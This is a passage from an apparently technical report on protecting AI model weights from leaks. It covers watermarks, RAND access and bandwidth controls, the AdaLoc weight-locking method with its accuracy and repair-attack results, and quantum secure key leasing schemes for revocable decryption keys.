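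### Tracing marks and legal action

After a plaintext leak, an owner can still try to identify the leaker. Analytics India Magazine reported that the LLaMA leaker had included a unique identifier code in the release, and that Meta used such codes to track down leakers. The code may have been the leaker's personal download link, in which case the leaker could have removed it by deleting a line of text, without changing the weights.

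A watermark is harder to remove because the owner hides it in the weights. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* that watermarks let an owner prove ownership after a theft but leave the stolen model fully usable. To trace a leak to a customer, the owner has to give each customer a differently marked copy, so customers can no longer all share one encrypted file. With a format like CryptoTensors, though, the owner could mark a few tensors and let customers share the rest. Two customers who compared their decrypted copies could find the differences and might be able to remove the marks.

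Even a perfect mark only helps the owner identify whom to pursue. Legal action is likely to work best against a company that openly sells a service based on the weights, since it has customers and money to lose. It is much less useful against thousands of anonymous downloaders. The prospect of a lawsuit may help more before a leak, by making customers careful with their copies.

### Limiting copies and outbound transfers

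An owner has far more options while the weights are still on its own servers. Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, set out safeguards for each phase of an AI system's life. The detailed list for weights in RAND's *Deploy* includes several that reduce the chance of a plaintext leak:

- Store weights on secure servers instead of local devices.
- Isolate that storage from outside access, and separate the systems that process weights from the rest of the network.
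- Let only authorised users store or transfer weights over the network.
- Keep a central inventory of models in production.
- Control who can physically enter the places where the weights are.

RAND does not list keeping fewer copies as a separate control, though storing weights only on secure servers has much the same effect. RAND also recommends regular backups, which create more copies for someone to steal. Owners should therefore encrypt backups and record them in the same inventory as everything else.

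Limiting outbound transfers works because a model's answers are much smaller than its weights. A server that generates 1,000 streams of text at 43 tokens per second each, with about four bytes per token, sends out roughly 172 KB per second. Its owner could cap outbound traffic at 200 KB per second without slowing the server down. The table shows how long copying the weights would take under that cap.

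| Weights | Size | Time at 200 KB per second |
|---|---|---|
| A model with 32 billion weights | 64 GB | 3.7 days |
| All four LLaMA models | 235 GB | 13.6 days |
| A model with a trillion weights | 2 TB | 116 days |

The LLaMA files took 98 minutes to download at full speed, so a cap like this gives the owner much more time to notice. A thief could shorten these times by first compressing the weights to a lower precision. The cap also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive, which is one reason RAND's list includes physical security.

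RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a much stricter design meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. The design divides the system into separate parts and uses data diodes, devices that let data through in only one direction. Connectivity is limited, operators cannot freely change the software, and entry is tightly restricted. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

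None of these limits would have stopped the person who leaked LLaMA, because Meta intended its researchers to download the weights. An owner who wants to distribute weights and still control them would need the files to be useless without something else, such as a key.

### AdaLoc: erasing the most influential weights

In November 2025, Wang and colleagues proposed AdaLoc, a method that removes a small part of a model's weights and uses that part as the access key. Without the key, the model still loads and runs, but its answers are little better than guesses.

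This key is not a cryptographic key. It is a list of positions in the model and the weight that belongs at each one. If S is the set of chosen positions and θᵢ is the weight at position i, then

key = {(i, θᵢ) for every i in S}.

To lock the model, the owner saves this list and sets all the weights on it to zero. To unlock it, an authorised user writes the saved values back.

AdaLoc chooses the positions by the size of their weights. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons, each with its own set of weights. For each neuron, the software adds up the weights, ignoring minus signs, so a neuron with weights 0.9, −1.2 and 0.7 scores 2.8. It then takes the 5% of neurons in each layer with the highest scores. The calculation needs no training data, so an owner can apply it to a finished model.

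Large weights tend to influence a network's output the most, so erasing them does a lot of damage. They also tend to change the most during further training, which makes them useful for updates.

For a 64 GB model, 5% of the weights is about 3.2 GB, a hundred million times the size of a 32-byte data key. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the values in a trusted execution environment, but they note that ARM's version, TrustZone, typically gives applications only around 10 MB of secure memory. An owner could use a smaller key for an easy task or store its values at lower precision, but neither would reduce 3.2 GB to near 10 MB. The positions of the values do not have to be secret, since anyone with the locked file can see where the zeros are.

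### Why updates change only the key

With earlier locking methods, updating a model could weaken its lock. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, normally changes all its weights, so the weights outside the key can end up able to do the new task without it. The owner then has to lock the model again and send everyone a new file.

AdaLoc avoids this by letting only the weights in the key change. When the owner trains the model on new data, the software adjusts the weights at positions in S to reduce the model's errors, and keeps

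new θⱼ = old θⱼ for every j outside S.

The locked file therefore stays the same after every update. Authorised users need to receive only the new key values, which total 3.2 GB for a 64 GB model.

Accuracy depends heavily on which weights are updated. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Updating all the weights gave 87.35% accuracy, and updating AdaLoc's 5% gave 88.88%. Updating a random 5% gave 28.57%, and updating the 5% with the smallest values gave 10.31%.

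They also tried keys covering 1% to 10% of the neurons. Keys of 1% to 4% were enough for simpler tasks such as CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten categories, but did badly on harder ones. Going above 5% brought little improvement.

### Accuracy with and without the key

Wang and colleagues compared AdaLoc with three earlier methods by locking a ResNet-152 model that recognised handwritten digits, then adapting it to pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and to the two collections of photographs. The table gives its accuracy after adaptation. Random guessing would score 1% on CIFAR-100 and about 10% on the other two.

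| Method | Fashion-MNIST: with key, without | CIFAR-10: with key, without | CIFAR-100: with key, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 93.07%, 87.19% | 94.27%, 91.80% | 87.35%, 87.01% |
| NNSplitter | 93.07%, 90.29% | 94.27%, 93.40% | 87.35%, 86.20% |
| CoreLocker | 93.07%, 81.71% | 94.27%, 80.07% | 87.35%, 76.26% |
| AdaLoc | 92.60%, 10.01% | 91.26%, 10.00% | 88.88%, 1.02% |

All four methods kept the original digit recogniser's accuracy at or near 10% without the key. After fine-tuning, the three older methods had largely stopped working, while AdaLoc still kept accuracy without the key at chance level.

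Limiting updates to the key sometimes lowers authorised users' scores. On CIFAR-10, they scored about three percentage points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. On TweetEval, which here tests how well a model judges the sentiment of tweets, the language model DeBERTa fell from 74.50% to 66.20%. That result does not fit Wang and colleagues' conclusion that authorised fine-tuning is indistinguishable from unrestricted fine-tuning on every model they tested.

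They also give a mathematical argument for why the lock works. If the owner erases a share α of the weights in each of L layers, starting with the largest, their upper limit on how much the model's outputs can vary shrinks to at most (1 − α)ᴸ of its original value. With α = 0.05, this is about 0.0004 for 152 layers but 0.54 for 12, so the argument is weak for a shallow network. Smaller outputs also do not necessarily mean wrong answers. A classifier picks the category with the highest score, so halving every score would leave its choices unchanged. The measured accuracies are better evidence that the lock works.

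### Attempts to repair the locked model

A thief who has only the locked file might try to retrain it. Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who could see and change every weight in the locked file and had up to 20% of the data for the task. The attacker fine-tuned the model to recover its accuracy. These were the attacker's best results:

| Task | Random guessing | After the attack | With the key |
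|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 28.3% | 92.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 26.6% | 91.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 6.1% | 88.88% |

After the attack, the model did better than guessing but was still useless for most purposes. The attack may not have been very strong, though. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 20% would be 10,000. A new image classifier trained on that many CIFAR-10 images, without the stolen file, would normally reach far more than 26.6% accuracy. Wang and colleagues describe the test only briefly and don't give the number of training steps or the attacker's starting values for the erased weights.

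The AdaLoc paper tested no other kind of attack. For distillation, pruning (removing weights) and adding small trainable modules, it relies on the analysis in the earlier CoreLocker paper, which dealt with models that do not change after the owner locks them. It also leaves out attackers who use knowledge of how AdaLoc chooses the key. Such an attacker would know that every erased neuron had a higher score than the remaining ones in its layer, and could concentrate on retraining the zeroed weights.

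Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that a supercomputer might need millions of years to crack a multi-layer network, but a thief needs only weights that work well enough, not the original ones. A 256-bit data key with one wrong bit decrypts the file into nonsense, whereas slightly wrong weights usually give a slightly worse model. Partial repairs are therefore a risk with AdaLoc but not with a properly encrypted file.

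The results also cover only models that classify images or text. Wang and colleagues say the abilities of generative models may be spread more widely across their weights, so the key may be smaller or less stable. They leave large language models such as LLaMA to future work.

### A customer with both the locked model and the key

Suppose a company gives a hospital a locked model and its key in January. The hospital writes the missing weights back and saves the full plaintext model as an ordinary file, which it can keep using after the contract ends in April. It could also keep the locked model and the key separately and combine them at any time, including after April.

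In July the company trains new key values and sends them to its other customers. The hospital's old key does not produce the new version, so the company can exclude the hospital from later versions, as AACS LA excluded revoked players from later discs. But the locked file has not changed, so if another customer passes on the July key, the hospital can combine it with the file it downloaded in January to get the new version.

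AdaLoc would not have stopped the LLaMA leak, because approved researchers would have needed the key to do any research, and one of them could have posted it with the locked files. AdaLoc helps if only the locked files leak, but ordinary encryption also handles that case, with a much smaller key and stronger protection against someone repairing the model without the key. AdaLoc's main advantage over encryption is that the owner can update a model by sending a small part of it.

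Wang and colleagues assume that trusted hardware stores and releases the key, and they exclude attacks on that hardware. If the hardware also runs the protected part of the model, and the customer cannot read the key from it, the customer has only the locked file. The owner can then cut the customer off by making the hardware stop, but revocation depends on the hardware, as it does under the Weight Custody Manifest.

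The AdaLoc paper lists key rotation and revocation as future work, although it suggests replacing the key after each update so that an exposed key cannot open later versions. Rotating AdaLoc's key is harder than rotating a cryptographic key. An owner can replace a data key with another random number and re-encrypt the same weights, but AdaLoc's key is part of the model, so changing its values means training a different version. An owner who wants to keep the same version could encrypt the AdaLoc key under an ordinary data key. Replacing that data key would mean re-encrypting 3.2 GB instead of 64 GB, which would take about four minutes to upload instead of 85 at 100 megabits per second. It would shut out a former customer who had saved the old data key but not the AdaLoc key it protects.

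Giving each customer a different AdaLoc key would not let the company revoke a single customer's access, because every key restores the same model. Different keys could also make the locked files easier to repair. Wang and colleagues tested keys made from a random half of the top 10% of neurons instead of all of the top 5%. If two customers' files were missing different random halves, each file would still contain about half of the neurons erased from the other, and a thief with both files could copy those neurons from one to the other.

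## Quantum keys: revocation when the key cannot be copied

When a contract ends, an owner can ask the customer to delete its keys. The customer may comply, but it cannot prove that it did. Suppose the customer is a hospital, and the owner asks for a deletion log, the USB stick that held the key, or permission to run a program that searches the hospital's disks. The hospital could copy the key to another drive before complying. The owner would see the same evidence whether or not the hospital kept a copy, because copying ordinary bits does not change the original. No procedure can avoid this while the hospital controls the equipment that holds the key.

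Theft of a key is hard to detect because "a perfect copy leaves no evidence" (Goyal and Raizes, 2025, *Proofs of No Intrusion*). *Revocable Cryptography from Learning with Errors* (Ananth, Poremba and Vaikuntanathan, 2023) gives the example of spies who stole the keys that protected mobile phone calls. Only Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the theft. The paper proposes decryption keys that a holder can verifiably give back, because each key is a quantum state instead of a string of bits.

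### What the no-cloning theorem rules out

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can also be in a superposition, a combination of both, such as (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. Measuring this qubit gives 0 or 1 with equal probability and destroys the combination.

The no-cloning theorem states that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. To see why, suppose a device turns |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum operations act on each part of a superposition separately, so the device turns (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 into

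(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2.

Two independent copies would instead be

(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2.

These are different states, so the device has not made a copy. The hospital therefore can't copy a quantum key before following the owner's deletion procedure.

### A key made of many short lists

Ananth and colleagues start from Dual-Regev, an existing public-key scheme, in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the holder of the decryption key can read the result. The public key consists of a table of numbers A and a list y. An ordinary decryption key is a list x of small numbers that satisfies

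Ax = y (mod q).

Many short lists satisfy this equation, but finding one is very hard without a trapdoor, a secret that the owner creates together with A.

For a toy example, let q = 101, A = (62, 81, 42) and y = 42. The list (1, 1, 0) works because 62 + 81 = 143, which leaves 42 after division by 101. The list (0, 0, 1) works too. The quantum key is a superposition of both:

(|1,1,0⟩ + |0,0,1⟩)/√2.

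A real key combines an enormous number of lists.

To encrypt one bit, a sender picks a random number, say 5, multiplies A and y by it, and adds small random errors. Multiplying A gives (7, 1, 8), and errors of 1, −1 and 2 turn this into (8, 0, 10). Multiplying y gives 8, and an error of 1 makes it 9. The sender leaves the 9 as it is to send a 0, or adds 50, about half of q, to get 59 and send a 1.

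The holder decrypts by subtracting. The list (1, 1, 0) gives 59 − (8 + 0) = 51, and (0, 0, 1) gives 59 − 10 = 49. Both are close to 50, so the bit is 1. A quantum computer does both calculations at once on the superposition and rounds the result before measuring it. Since both lists give the same rounded answer, the measurement reveals the bit without revealing which list produced it. This leaves the key almost unchanged, so the hospital can use it again.

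### Returning the key and checking it

To give up access, the hospital sends the quantum state back. The owner uses the trapdoor to test whether it is still the original superposition. If the hospital had measured its key, recorded (1, 1, 0) and sent back only that list, the test in the toy example would accept it half the time. In the real scheme, a single list of m numbers would pass with probability at most about 1 in 2ᵐ, where m is in the thousands or more.

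Ananth and colleagues define security through a game between the owner and an attacker.

1. The owner gives the attacker the public key and the quantum key.
2. The owner asks for the key back. The attacker returns some quantum state and may keep another. If the returned state fails the test, the game ends.
3. The attacker chooses a message. The owner sends back either an encryption of it under the same public key or random numbers.
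4. The attacker guesses which one it was.

The scheme is secure if the attacker can do only negligibly better than tossing a coin. The public key never changes, which is an advantage over the usual remedy of replacing both keys. *A Simple Framework for Secure Key Leasing* (Kitagawa, Morimae and Yamakawa, 2024) points out that a sender who has not heard about a replacement may keep using the old public key, and the former holder can read those messages.

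The proof shows that an attacker who won this game could also solve a problem that researchers believe is infeasible. If the attacker can still decrypt, whatever they kept must contain enough information to extract a short list, say (1, 1, 0). Measuring the returned state gives a short list as well, very probably a different one, such as (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (1, 1, −1), and

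62 + 81 − 42 = 101,

which is 0 modulo 101. Finding a short combination that gives zero is called the short integer solution problem. It is easy with three numbers, but nobody knows an efficient way to do it for a large table, even with a quantum computer. The proof also assumes the hardness of learning with errors, the problem of telling noisy multiples like (8, 0, 10) from random numbers. Both problems have to remain hard for attackers with considerably more computing time than cryptographers usually assume.

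This proof covers only attackers whose returned state passes the test almost every time. It does not rule out an attack that passes 1% of the time and leaves the attacker still able to decrypt whenever it passes. If 300 customers tried such an attack, about three would succeed. In 2023, Ananth and colleagues could rule out these attacks only by assuming a conjecture.

### Proving deletion with an ordinary message

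Returning a quantum state requires a quantum channel between the hospital and the owner. A second version of the scheme replaces the return with a deletion certificate, an ordinary list of numbers that the hospital could send by email.

When the owner creates the key, it hides a random string in the superposition's phases. In the toy example, a phase could be a minus sign:

(|1,1,0⟩ − |0,0,1⟩)/√2.

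This key decrypts just as well as the one with a plus sign. To delete the key, the hospital applies a quantum Fourier transform, which turns information in the phases into measurable numbers, and sends the owner the result. The owner uses the trapdoor to recover the hidden string and checks that it is correct.

The hospital can copy the certificate freely, but producing one uses up the key. It can measure the key to get a short list that decrypts messages, or measure the phases to get a valid certificate, but it cannot do both under the same hardness assumptions. The proof of this version has the same gap for attackers who only sometimes pass.

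### Improvements since 2023

Researchers usually call this secure key leasing. *Public Key Encryption with Secure Key Leasing* (2023), which appeared at about the same time, works with any ordinary public-key scheme that resists quantum attacks. It also covers attackers who pass the check only occasionally, but the holder has to return a quantum state. *Quantum Key-Revocable Dual-Regev Encryption, Revisited* (Ananth, Hu and Huang, 2024) removed the need for the conjecture in the Dual-Regev scheme. Kitagawa, Morimae and Yamakawa then combined ordinary deletion certificates with any standard public-key scheme. Their design stays secure even if the owner's checking key leaks after it has accepted a certificate. As far as they knew, such a leak completely broke every earlier construction.

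In these schemes the owner still needs a quantum device to make the key. *Quantum Key Leasing for PKE and FHE with a Classical Lessor* (Chardouvelis, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) removed that requirement. The owner sends the customer an ordinary message, which the customer uses to prepare the quantum key on its own machine. Deletion also works by ordinary messages. *A Unified Approach to Quantum Key Leasing with a Classical Lessor* (Kitagawa, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended this arrangement to keys for digital signatures and pseudorandom functions.

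*The Entire Quantum Computer on a Classical Leash* (Kalai, Khurana and Raizes, October 2026) shows that whenever an owner with a quantum computer could efficiently check a returned key, an owner without one can check it by exchanging ordinary messages with the customer's quantum computer. The customer supplies the key, the owner supplies the secret information needed to check it, and only the owner learns the result. The protocol then discards the key. Its security assumes that learning with errors is hard for quantum computers.

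When a company leases keys to many customers, several of them might pool their keys to make a copy. Some earlier schemes did not prevent this attack. *Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption* (2025) addresses this kind of collusion.

Noise is a more immediate obstacle. Xu and Takeuchi (2026), in *Error-tolerant secure key leasing for quantum decryption keys in public-key encryption*, note that a slightly damaged key may produce a certificate that the owner rejects, even though the customer behaved honestly. The owner could accept a few errors, but this can be dangerous. Suppose a key has 100 parts, the owner accepts one wrong certificate, and senders guard against noise by encrypting the same bit for every part. A dishonest customer can delete 99 parts, invent a certificate for the last one and pass the check, then use the part it kept to decrypt every new message.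 Xu and Takeuchi avoid this by encoding messages with a suitable error-correcting code instead of repetition, and by calculating how many errors the owner can safely accept.

Owners may also want to check for theft before a contract ends. They cannot use a deletion certificate for this because producing one destroys the key. Goyal and Raizes designed a test that leaves the quantum data intact, so a server can repeatedly show that no intruder has taken enough of the data to recover an encrypted message. Kalai and colleagues extended such tests to leased decryption keys.

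### What the hospital can keep after returning the key

Suppose the hospital decrypts a model's weights in January and returns its quantum key in April. The key passes the owner's test, but the hospital may still have a plaintext copy of the weights. This doesn't count as a failure in the security game, because the attacker wins only by reading a message that the owner sends after getting the key back.

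The owner would probably not encrypt the weights directly under the quantum scheme. Dual-Regev encrypts each bit as m + 1 numbers, and the proof requires m to be at least 2n log₂ q, where n is the number of rows in A. If, for illustration, n is 1,000 and q is 64 bits long, the smallest allowed m is 128,000 and each encrypted bit takes up about 1 MB. A 64 GB model would grow to more than 500 million GB.

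Encrypting only the 256-bit data key would take about 260 MB, which is manageable. The quantum key would then be a wrapping key. But the hospital could save the data key after unwrapping it, and returning the quantum key would not affect that copy.

Returning the quantum key does protect data keys that the hospital has never unwrapped. If the hospital licensed ten models and opened two, the owner would not need to re-encrypt the other eight, but would have to know which ones the hospital had opened, perhaps by handing out each wrapped key only on request. The return also protects later models encrypted under the same public key, but an owner can already exclude a former customer from those without quantum equipment.

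The hospital could also refuse to return the key. It could measure the quantum state, get a short list such as (1, 1, 0), and share it as an ordinary decryption key. The no-cloning theorem does not prevent this. The hospital would then fail the owner's test, so a contract could require a deposit that the owner refunds only after a successful return. If the return fails, the owner has to replace the public key and re-encrypt, as with an ordinary key.

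Unclonable decryption keys are meant to stop even an uncooperative holder from making a second working key. But Kitagawa, Morimae and Yamakawa noted that all existing constructions relied on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs. Nobody had yet built this kind of obfuscation from well-studied assumptions that hold against quantum computers.

Even a cooperative hospital would need a quantum memory that preserves the key for the whole contract, and ordinary servers have none. With the illustrative values above, storing 128,000 numbers of 64 qubits each would take about 8.2 million reliable qubits.

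### Running a model without decrypting its weights

The 2023 paper by Ananth and colleagues also includes a revocable form of homomorphic encryption. A cloud provider could run an encrypted model on an encrypted prompt and send the encrypted answer to the hospital, which would decrypt it with a leased quantum key. The provider would never have plaintext weights in memory to copy. After returning the key, the hospital could no longer decrypt new answers.

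This works only if the hospital cannot get the encrypted weights. Its key opens anything encrypted under the same public key, so a hospital with the weights file could decrypt the model and then return the key. The provider and the hospital would have to be separate organisations that did not cooperate against the owner. Functional encryption might avoid this problem, because its keys reveal only the result of a chosen calculation. Versions with leased keys exist, but they too require quantum keys.

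The homomorphic scheme's ciphertexts are also much too large for a language model. If q has 64 bits, the scheme encrypts each bit as a table with m + 1 rows and 64(m + 1) columns. With m = 128,000, one encrypted bit takes up about 8.4 TB, or 130 times the size of the unencrypted 64 GB model.

Each step of the calculation is a NAND gate, a basic logic operation on two bits, and requires multiplying tables of this size. The owner has to set the maximum number of successive gates when creating the key, and a higher maximum makes the tables larger. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes at least hundreds of gates, and a model with 32 billion weights typically does about 32 billion multiplications for each token.
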